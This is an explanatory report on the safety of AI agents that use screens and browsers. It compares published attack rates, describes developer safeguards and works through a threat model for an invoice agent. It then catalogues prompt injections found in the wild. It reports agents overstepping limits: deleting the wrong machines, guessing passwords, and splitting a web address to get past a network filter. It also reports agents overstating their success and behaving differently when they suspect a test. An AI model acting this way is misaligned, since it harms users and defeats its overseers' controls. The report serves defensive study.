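Published figures also lag behind the products. ChatGPT has used GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol since November 2026, but the 8.5% figure is for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and results for Fable 5 or 5.1 don't necessarily apply to it. Newer models are often more resistant, but sometimes only slightly. On Gray Swan's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by less than one percentage point.

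### What a comparable figure would state

To compare two companies' attack success rates, a reader would need to know the following about each:

- the exact model, product and mode, and the date of the test
- who wrote the attacks, which models they practised on, and whether they could adapt to this one
- the number of scenarios and of attempts in each, with raw counts for both
- which safeguards were on, with a second result without them
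- what counted as a success, who or what decided, and how serious the harm was
- whether the agent always encountered the attack
- how many ordinary tasks the agent completed under the same settings
- whether the developer had trained on these scenarios or similar ones

The next table applies some of these points to the three best-known results. "Not stated" means the company's account of the test doesn't include the information.

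| | Opus 5, browser: 0% | Opus 5, Gray Swan: 2.0% | GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan: 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Professional red-teamers | Contest participants | Contest participants |
| Scenarios | 129 | 28 | Not stated |
| Attempts per scenario | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Safeguards | Auto mode | None added | On, but not specified |
| Result under the opposite setting | 3.70% of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
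| Kept out of training | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with Gray Swan, so they could run their current models on the same 1,810 attacks, once with each product's normal safeguards and once without. A browser test would take more work because it would have to run inside each company's product and use new attacks, since models could already have been trained on the old ones.

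## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can do harm without an attacker, either by doing more than an honest user asked or by helping a user who means harm. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra oversteps much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes discloses data or works around a restriction. Models refuse most openly harmful computer tasks, although Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to refuse about one in seven.

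### Doing more than the user asked

In one case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and stopped after the user objected. The case comes from a simulation of internal use, so any lost work may not have been real.

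Other cases certainly happened on real machines. Anthropic found sessions in which Claude, working for the company's staff, deleted files or changed live services' databases without adequate permission. During a test, an early version of Claude Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service. According to Anthropic, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open.

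Willison describes a milder case, in which he asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left his computer. When he came back, the agent was opening a window in his regular Firefox browser and navigating to the part of the page with the problem. He hadn't told it to control a browser. Looking at the page was a sensible way to investigate, but people's regular browsers are often logged in to their accounts, and he hadn't offered the agent that access.

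In each case, the agent was trying to finish the job and ran into an obstacle or a gap in its instructions. None of these accounts involves an unwanted purchase, but when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for such behaviour, unauthorised transactions were the most common failure.

### OpenAI's workplace test

OpenAI gives its models browser and computer tasks in realistic office software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks are designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. For instance, the agent might have to send a contract to Alex when the address book lists two people with that name.

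The company ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, which users get by default. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
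| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Some category rates are higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI presumably calculated each using only the tasks designed to test that category. The card doesn't say how many tasks there were, so it's hard to tell whether small differences are due to chance.

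The policy reduced Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only 0.4 points. Astra's training had already made it careful with consequential actions, so the written policy may have added little. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, where data ends up somewhere it shouldn't. That rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, but the rise is probably noise.

One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step, whereas an agent can disclose data in an ordinary step such as attaching the wrong spreadsheet. An agent that hasn't noticed it is about to disclose data has no reason to ask. Sol's results fit this explanation. The policy cut its unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, but its data exfiltration by little more than a third.

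A more capable model isn't necessarily more careful. With the policy, Sol did slightly worse than the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Luna (7.2%) and Terra (5.7%).

For dots, its always-on agents, OpenAI used a harder selection of these tasks and a stricter definition of failure. Dots caused severe unintended outcomes in 0.84% of the tasks. In a separate test, one agent handled a long series of tasks while the limits of its authority changed, often without the user saying so. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Longer runs give an agent more chances to overstep, which probably explains much of the increase. None of the violations was severe, and typical ones were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document.

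Dots did better when somebody told them about a change. In another test, they passed all 17 cases in which their permissions explicitly changed partway through a task.

### Barriers and uninvited conversations

OpenAI's test on respecting warnings begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. The agent should accept the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI created the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on it. Most of the situations are low-stakes, and the test leaves out the external controls that would stop some of these attempts.

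Both models tried to bypass the barrier much less often in a similar test, where the barrier was a refusal from Auto-review, a separate model that checks risky commands in Codex. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. An Auto-review refusal tells the agent not to try anything similar, whereas an error message may only report that something failed. Trying another way after an error is often right in ordinary computer work, so the agent has to judge whether a rule or a fault caused the error, and Sol usually assumed it was a fault.

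A test by the UK's AI Security Institute also shows how much clear limits help. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be open by accident. OpenAI reports that in 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by using a false identity to get malicious code into another open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

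OpenAI's message-board test, described earlier as a test of planted text, also measures whether agents start conversations that nobody requested. GPT-5.6 Sol joined in on the board in 84% of runs, and Astra in 27%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol joined in about as often as Astra, but it followed the board's improper instructions in 11% of runs, which Astra never did. Astra's result therefore doesn't hold for every GPT-6 model.

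Dots never joined in, probably because their policy restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed agents that work for the same user contacting each other, but none of these measurements covers that.

### Overeager Claude models

Anthropic's closest equivalent for screen-based agents is a set of desktop tasks that cannot be completed as intended. For example, the user asks Claude to forward an email that doesn't exist. Claude should report the problem, but an overeager model might write the missing email and send it. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, resorted to such workarounds slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Instructions discouraging this behaviour made it less common.

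Anthropic also studied destructive actions in coding. It took real sessions in which Claude had done something destructive, went back to the moment before, and let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8. It was also more likely to bypass safety checks, and its actions had wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic calls such behaviour rare and says it flags 1% to 2% of sessions, but it isn't clear whether that means ordinary sessions or these reruns.

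Clear instructions do not always prevent this behaviour. In one simulated session, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to get past the filter. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output described this step as a deliberate trick. Anthropic warns that the tool's output can include invented details, but even without that evidence, splitting the address is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

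Anthropic reports that reckless behaviour fell significantly with Opus 5, but that the model ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one internal session, its instructions prohibited using a certain command to fetch web pages. The model reasoned that the rule would be absurd if taken literally, used the command anyway and didn't tell the user.

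Opus 5 also tended to do more than it was asked. When a user asked it to explain some code, it found a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, and then fixed it and added six tests. It told the user about the changes and offered to undo them. Similarly, a browser agent asked to move a dental check-up might also cancel a meeting that clashes with the new time.

The two companies' results can't be combined into a ranking, because they count different things:

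| Measure | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace test | Any unintended outcome | Office tasks designed to provoke mistakes | 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, with the policy |
| Replay of staff tasks | A serious action the user would strongly object to | Real coding tasks at OpenAI, with a new ending | 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Reruns of destructive sessions | Destructive actions within the next eight steps | Sessions at Anthropic that had already gone wrong | Mythos 5 worse than Opus 4.8 |
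| Internal monitoring | Attempts to get round restrictions | Single model responses at Anthropic | Under 0.01% for Claude Opus 5 |

The last figure looks best partly because it is measured per model response, the smallest unit used. A long task can take dozens of responses. If tasks took 50 responses each, a rate of 0.01% per response would mean that up to 0.5% of tasks included such an attempt.

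### Users who ask for something harmful

When the user is malicious, a lot depends on whether the model refuses. Anthropic tests this with 112 harmful tasks for an agent with a screen and a command line. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The table also shows results from a coding test with 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Neither test includes the extra safeguards that surround the model in a product.

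| Model | Refused harmful computer tasks | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with permitted coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.8% | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.7% | 95.2% | 94.8% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many malicious coding requests as Mythos Preview did, but it had the lowest refusal rate on computer tasks. A model's caution in one kind of work evidently doesn't carry over fully to another. Mythos Preview refused the most in both tests but was also the least helpful with permitted coding. Anthropic doesn't report a matching set of harmless computer tasks, so some of the refusals on computer tasks may reflect general reluctance rather than better judgement.

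Mythos 5 occasionally agreed to compile or organise information about individuals. Fable 5 is the same model with added classifiers, but these target subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, so they would probably do little to stop a stalker. Opus 5 refused harmful computer tasks more consistently than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says the largest improvements were on requests to gather information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

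OpenAI likewise found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm in requests to agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives help with planning a violent attack and with fraud as examples. OpenAI scored the model's actions as well as its final answer, which matters because an agent could cause harm before giving an acceptable final answer.

A harmful job is easiest to recognise when the request states its purpose. In another test, Anthropic told its models to run a social media campaign to discourage people from voting for a certain candidate, and the fully trained models refused essentially from the start. They were capable of much of the work, since a version of Mythos 5 with less safety training met 67.1% of the criteria for a successful campaign.

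When a model works on a screen, it often has much less evidence of what the user intends. Suppose a man wants to follow a former partner. If he asks for a file on where she lives, works and spends her evenings, the model will probably refuse. But he could ask the agent, one request at a time, to find a profile, look up an employer's address, open a gym's timetable and put some notes in a spreadsheet. A recruiter or an old friend might make any of these requests.

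A user can also hide a harmful purpose by spreading it across many ordinary actions. An agent that fills all of a dentist's free slots under false names presses the same Confirm button as one that makes a real appointment, so a classifier that examines only the next action finds nothing unusual. Only a system that keeps a record of the earlier bookings can detect the harm, and the user can hide those bookings by starting a new conversation for each one.

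Companies can partly address this by monitoring an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI already does so for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, where repeated suspicious requests can lead to a review, restrictions or a ban. The same method would suit mass bookings, but it would work less well against the stalker, who needs only a handful of requests and could split them between ChatGPT and Claude.

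### From provoked failures to ordinary use

Most of these tests use situations chosen because models fail in them, so their failure rates should be well above those in daily use. For a more realistic measure, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write new endings, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour.

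Astra received 34 flags for serious actions, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour, gave it far more permissions than the job needed, and turned off approval for individual actions.

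Astra did much better than Sol in both tests. Its failure rate was nearly 50 times as high in the workplace test as in the other, although the workplace test also counts less serious outcomes. Provoked failures therefore seem useful for comparing one model with the next, but not for estimating how often a user will have trouble.

A rate of 0.063% would still mean about 630 serious actions in every million tasks. Minor misbehaviour was common and was flagged on 13.6% of Astra's tasks, usually because the model overstated its confidence or success. OpenAI warns that its staff's coding work differs from what customers do. The figures are even less informative about shopping or email in a browser.

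Good results in one test also don't guarantee good results in a related one. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking challenges and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's exercises, Astra went after forbidden targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. OpenAI had cautioned that Astra's perfect result was limited evidence about other tasks.

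Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the replayed staff tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding every task where either model mentioned one. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer argues that Astra's awareness makes it hard to tell whether the model is safe or just knew it was being graded. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found mentions of a possible test in 41% to 51% of its samples and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

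Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to maximise profit. Anthropic reports that the model considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It might have paid a real customer, so some misbehaviour in tests could be less likely in ordinary use. The greater danger is that an agent could mistake a real shop or inbox for a simulation and be just as careless there.

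## What is left to developers who build on the models?

Developers who build their own agents get the model's training and some screening from the provider, but must supply most other protections themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advise them to isolate the agent's machine, limit the websites it can reach and ask a person before consequential actions. The providers usually can't enforce this advice, because the developer's own program carries out every click. The best published safety results come from tests with the companies' own protections switched on, so they don't measure the security of an agent that a developer builds.

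### The last check before a click

Developers reach a computer-use model through an API, and their own program acts as the harness in the loop described at the start. When the task is to enter an invoice, the program might receive a proposed action like this, in a simplified version of Google's format:

```
action: click
x: 500, y: 820
intent: "Save the bill"
safety_decision: require_confirmation
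```

When a model outputs a request to click, the developer's program still has to decide whether to allow the click and, if so, carry it out. In OpenAI's format, the request already has the status "completed" at this point, but this only means that the model has finished writing it.

Even an allowed action can go wrong at this stage. Google's models give positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000, so in a window 1,440 pixels wide, an x-coordinate of 500 means pixel 720. A program that skipped the conversion would click at pixel 500, perhaps on a different button.

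Every action passes through the developer's program, which can block it whatever the model has read. OpenAI tells developers that a request from the model is not permission from the user, and that written instructions to the model don't replace checks in code.

One of OpenAI's sample programs, written for a made-up parcel-pickup page, accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside the borders of one control. It measures the control's position again immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed. It also blocks all network requests and makes at most six requests to the model. At the end, it reads the page itself instead of relying on the model's report. An attacker who planted instructions could do almost nothing with this agent, but most real tasks need more freedom.

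The check is harder to write when the model returns a script, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, because someone who approves a whole script has only a rough idea of what it will do. OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions inside the functions the script calls. For example, a "submit" function could always ask the user first. OpenAI also warns that Node.js's vm module and a restricted set of Python variables, two common ways to confine a script within a running program, are not security boundaries. The script should run in a disposable container or virtual machine, away from the developer's passwords and API keys.

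### What the providers screen

Google's computer-use tool became generally available on 30 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A safety system classifies each proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. Its seven policies cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to data, privacy consent and legal terms, and developers can disable some of them. But the system may still require confirmation after a policy is disabled, according to a note added in June and listed in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), which tracks Google's documentation.

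Google also offers a scan that checks screenshots for planted instructions and blocks the agent when it finds any. The scan is off by default, so a developer who copies Google's shortest example doesn't get it.

By default, classifiers scan what Anthropic's tools return. When they find a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The warning goes to the model the attacker is trying to mislead, not to the developer's program. Anthropic acknowledges that this may not suit agents that run without a human, and its support staff can turn the scan off. Developers of unattended agents have the most reason to remove the scan, even though nobody is watching their agents for mistakes.

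OpenAI can attach "pending safety checks" to a request from its computer tool, and the developer's program has to acknowledge them before the model will continue. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports a check labelled "malicious_instructions". OpenAI's example for the script method doesn't handle these checks, so developers who follow the company's recommendation for Astra might not receive them.

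The table compares the three companies' documentation as of late 2026. Anthropic's advice on machines, sites and approval comes from its list of precautions for the computer-use tool.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default screening | Safety checks on requests from the computer tool | Scan of screenshots and other tool results | Classification of proposed actions; injection scan is optional |
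| Signal of risk | Pending checks that the program must acknowledge | Warning to the model | Allowed, confirmation required or blocked |
| Ways to remove actions | Offer only selected operations | Disable individual tools | Exclude individual actions |
| Isolated machine | Isolated browser or virtual machine | Virtual machine or container with minimal privileges | Virtual machine, container or restricted browser profile |
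| Allowed sites | List of allowed sites and actions | List of allowed sites | List of allowed sites, or a weaker list of banned ones |
| Human approval | Just before purchases, deletions, messages and similar actions | Before decisions with real consequences | Whenever the safety system requires it, plus the developer's own rules |
| Logs | Not on its main safety list; advises checking the actual outcome | Log all actions and review them | Log prompts, screenshots, safety responses, and proposed and executed actions |

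Google's signal is the easiest to build on, because a program can respond to each of the three values with a fixed rule. Anthropic gives the most protection to a developer who changes no settings, at least against planted instructions.

The companies give different advice on when an agent should ask the user for confirmation. Google's sample instructions tell the model to fill in the whole form and ask before the final click. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask before typing. Asking before typing is safer, as explained earlier.

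A confirmation request also achieves nothing if the program answers it automatically. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a starter kit from Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents, acknowledges every OpenAI safety check by default. Steel tells developers to change this before real use. Google's own Python sample has a function for asking the user, but it only prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE". This is clearly a placeholder, but a developer could leave it in a finished product. The programmer on OpenAI's forum asked how to make the agent ignore the check.

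Microsoft and Amazon mostly resell other companies' computer-use models to developers. Microsoft's Foundry guide requires a virtual machine or sandbox, and its Azure guide shows the same field for pending safety checks as OpenAI's format. Both guides describe the older computer-use-preview model, which OpenAI shut down on its own platform on 23 July 2026, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*. Developers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry get only earlier, beta versions of Anthropic's tool, and should ask whether those versions include the default scan.

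### Protections that stay in the apps

A developer gets the resistance that a company has trained into its model, but many of the protections described earlier belong to the company's own apps:

- Chrome's site limits and its User Alignment Critic don't protect a developer who runs Gemini in a separate automated browser.
- Anthropic's auto mode checks Claude's next action before it happens. The documentation for the computer-use tool describes only the scan of what Claude reads.
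- Claude in Chrome can have 1Password fill in a login without giving Claude the password. For developers whose agents need to log in, Anthropic suggests putting the username and password in the prompt, and warns that logins make the results of an injection worse.
- ChatGPT's confirmation policy applies to its users by default. OpenAI gives developers sample wording to adapt, but they have to write the checks that enforce it.
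- Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork's agent in a full virtual machine with access only to a selected workspace, according to InfoQ (2026). API developers have to build an equivalent.

Misuse is also harder to monitor through an API, because many people may use a product that has a single account with the provider. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial remedy from November. Developers can tag requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user, so Google can trace abuse to one person without penalising the whole project.

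These differences affect which of the published results a developer can use. The next table lists the results discussed earlier that seem most relevant.

| Published result | Protection in the test | Nearest figure for an API developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser attacks: 0% | Auto mode | Between 0% and 3.70%, the rate without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, desktop attacks: 5.11% | Scan of tool results | Probably similar, if the default scan is on |
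| GPT-5.6 Sol, unintended outcomes in office tasks: 8.0% | Confirmation policy | 18.8% without such a policy |
| GPT-6 Astra, unintended outcomes in office tasks: 3.0% | Confirmation policy | 3.4% without such a policy |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks: 8.5% in 15 attempts | Unspecified safeguards | Unknown |

Even the last column is only a rough guide. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a test result describes the whole system, made up of the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task. They cite a study in which the design of a coding agent's commands and feedback affected its performance, even though the model was the same.

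A developer can also make an agent safer by limiting what it can do. An agent that can only save drafts is fairly safe even if attacks often succeed against its model, whereas full access to a company's bank account makes an agent dangerous even if attacks rarely succeed. Chen and colleagues trace some failures to the permissions, logins and tools that a developer gives an agent at deployment, even when the failures first appear as bad decisions by the model.

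### Frameworks and hosted browsers

Developers don't have to build the agent's machine or the whole loop themselves. OpenAI has ready-made integrations for Browserbase, which hosts browsers, and for Browser Use, which provides an open-source library and a cloud browser. It also supports hosted desktops from Daytona and E2B. OpenAI's *Agents API* can also supply a sandbox on OpenAI's own servers, and Google Cloud made its computer-use sandboxes generally available on 9 September 2026.

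Hosted browser services save developers a lot of work by starting the browser, keeping the session going between steps and isolating it from the developer's own computers. Some also let the developer restrict which sites a session can reach. OpenAI advises developers to set a time limit and close the session even if the run fails, since a forgotten browser could stay logged in to somebody's account. Using a host also gives another company access to the agent's pages, under that company's own data policy.

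Developers who use a hosted browser or computer still have to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Steel points out that a hosted browser isolates the agent but doesn't determine whether text on a page should override the task. Steel also leaves approvals and logging to the developer. Orgo, which rents out whole computers, tells customers that anything the agent does stays on that one computer. This is true of files and malware, but not of an email the agent has sent or an invoice it has paid.

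Orgo can also run the agent loop for the customer. Orgo's software then makes the last check before each click, so the customer needs to know how it handles any safety check it receives.

### An agent that enters supplier invoices

Suppose a company receives 500 supplier invoices a month as PDF attachments and wants an agent to enter them in its accounting system. (The company and its figures are invented.)

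The safest agent might be one that doesn't use a screen. If the accounting system has an API, a model without any tools could read each invoice and return the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and purchase-order number. An ordinary program could then check these values and enter them through the API. Zhu and Cai note that a service can check and record this kind of structured request more easily than a series of clicks. An instruction planted in an invoice could change the five values but not start any other action.

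Many older systems have no suitable API, so assume the agent has to use the accounting website. The company could set it up like this:

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Account | Can read purchase orders and save draft bills for existing suppliers; can't edit suppliers, approve bills or pay them |
| Email | No access; a separate program collects the attachments |
| Machine | A new virtual machine for each invoice, with only that PDF on it |
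| Network | The accounting website only; the program that calls the model runs outside the machine |
| Login | The program signs in, so the model never receives the password |
| Actions | Only those needed to fill in and save a draft, with a limit of 40 |
| Approval | A clerk reviews every draft that doesn't match a purchase order and a delivery record; a manager authorises payments |
| Logs | The PDF, screenshots, proposed and executed actions, safety warnings and the clerk's decisions |

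The approval rule is a compromise, because a clerk who had to approve all 500 drafts would probably start doing so out of habit. If 400 of them match the company's records, the clerk can review the other 100 carefully. If the company uses Gemini, Google's policy on financial records may also trigger an approval request for every draft. Disabling that policy would be reasonable here because the account can't pay anyone, but the company should still switch on the injection scan.

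Now suppose a criminal breaks into a supplier's email account and sends a convincing invoice for £1,240. White text in the PDF says the supplier has changed banks and gives the agent several instructions. The provider's scan may catch the text, or the model may ignore it. OpenAI tells developers to treat a PDF as untrusted even if the user supplied it, so the text has no authority even though an employee forwarded the invoice. But assume these defences fail and the agent tries to follow the instructions.

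| Planted instruction | What stops it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Change the supplier's bank account | The agent's account can't edit suppliers | The agent writes the new account number in the draft's notes |
| Approve and pay the bill | The agent's account can't do either | The draft waits for a person as usual |
| Enter £12,400 instead of £1,240 | The amount doesn't match the purchase order | The clerk overlooks the extra zero |
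| Send the supplier list to a website | The machine can't reach the site | The agent copies other suppliers' prices into the notes |
| Do the same with the next invoice | The next invoice gets a new machine | Text saved in the accounting system remains there |
| Write "new bank details confirmed by phone" in the notes | Nothing so far | A manager believes the note and pays the criminal |

The notes field is the biggest remaining weakness, because the agent is allowed to type in it and people later read it as if a colleague had written it. If the supplier can view its bills online, the criminal could also use the notes to collect other suppliers' prices. The company's program should reject any text the agent tries to enter in the notes field. The company should also confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file.

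Some risk remains in the fields the agent has to fill in. If the company accepts differences of up to 2% from the purchase order, planted text could add £24.80 to this bill without review. It could also give the number of another open order for a similar amount. Someone could also send an invoice for goods that never arrived, as they could to a human clerk. This fraud requires no planted text, and only the delivery record would expose it.

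The criminal could deceive an employee instead of the agent. In an Anthropic test reported by InfoQ, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to find cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Scanning for planted instructions is little help because the request comes from the real user. In the invoice system, a clerk who fell for a call from someone posing as the supplier might tell the agent to change the bank details. The agent would probably try, but the limits on its account would stop it.

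Only the company can find out how well its arrangement works. It could put different planted instructions in 100 test invoices and count how many produce a wrong draft that nobody catches. Even if none did, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 3%. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, which can happen without any change to its own code. From 15 December 2026, for example, Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

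## Have criminals used these attacks, and what do public authorities advise?

Criminals have planted instructions for AI agents on public websites, but as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly traced a large loss to a hijacked browser agent. In the clearest theft by a similar method, an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a chatbot's wallet, and most of the money later came back. Public authorities still advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk work, because they doubt that developers can fully prevent prompt injection.

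### Planted instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for planted instructions. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", but most of the matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. So it then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged to the page's normal text, and had people check the results.

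Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI system to change its tone. Others were requests to recommend a business, add context to a summary or leave the site alone. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were attempts to steal data, and some contained commands to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

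The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

The scan probably missed some of the most dangerous attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private email and calendar invites, which researchers have used to hijack agents. A search for known phrases could also miss a cover story like the one Zenity used against Atlas.

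Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a catalogue in March 2026 based on its own monitoring data. It describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for writing and hiding instructions. Some pages shrink the text to nothing or push it off-screen. Others split a command between several page elements, or use a script to add the text after the page has loaded, when a security scan may already have finished.

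Most of what Unit 42 found was simpler than that. Ordinary visible text was the most common way to deliver an instruction, at 37.8%, and 85.2% relied on persuasion to get the model to obey, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a test. Simple methods can still work, since the comment that started Zenity's attack on Atlas was also visible.

The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. One page contained an instruction to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, and 6.2% sought unauthorised transactions, including a $5,000 PayPal payment. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages these percentages cover. It also rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed the instruction, so a "critical" rating for "delete your database" isn't evidence that any database was deleted.

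Some attackers target companies' automated checks instead of users' agents. In December 2025, Unit 42 found an advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real advertising platform.

The security company Forcepoint found ten more planted instructions in April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, attackers planted them for purposes including fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

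### Attempts to take real money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two live scams that look more like ordinary crime. The first used a fake documentation website for a piece of Python software, with keywords that pushed the site to the top of search results.

Suppose a programmer's agent searches for help with this software and opens the scam page. Hidden text on the page says that the agent must buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error, and links to a card payment. The same claim appears in the structured data that search engines use to identify what a page is about. Some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. Buyers can also pay in cryptocurrency, and those who do get a fake licence key. People who visit the site see the payment options too, so the scam doesn't depend entirely on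 agents.

A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate. A payment of $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and would probably fall within an agent's spending limit. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount requested on the site, so they may have come from earlier scams. There is no confirmed case of an agent paying the scammer.

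Zscaler then tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tried made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are now fairly old.

Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each pointing to a similar website. One of these websites claims to sell running shoes, and its hidden text tells the agent to buy them immediately or fail a test. That website is also among Unit 42's 12 cases from March, so some of the apparently separate cases in these catalogues may be the work of the same people.

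The second scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. A developer could prevent this error by giving the agent the official addresses in advance.

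### Documented losses

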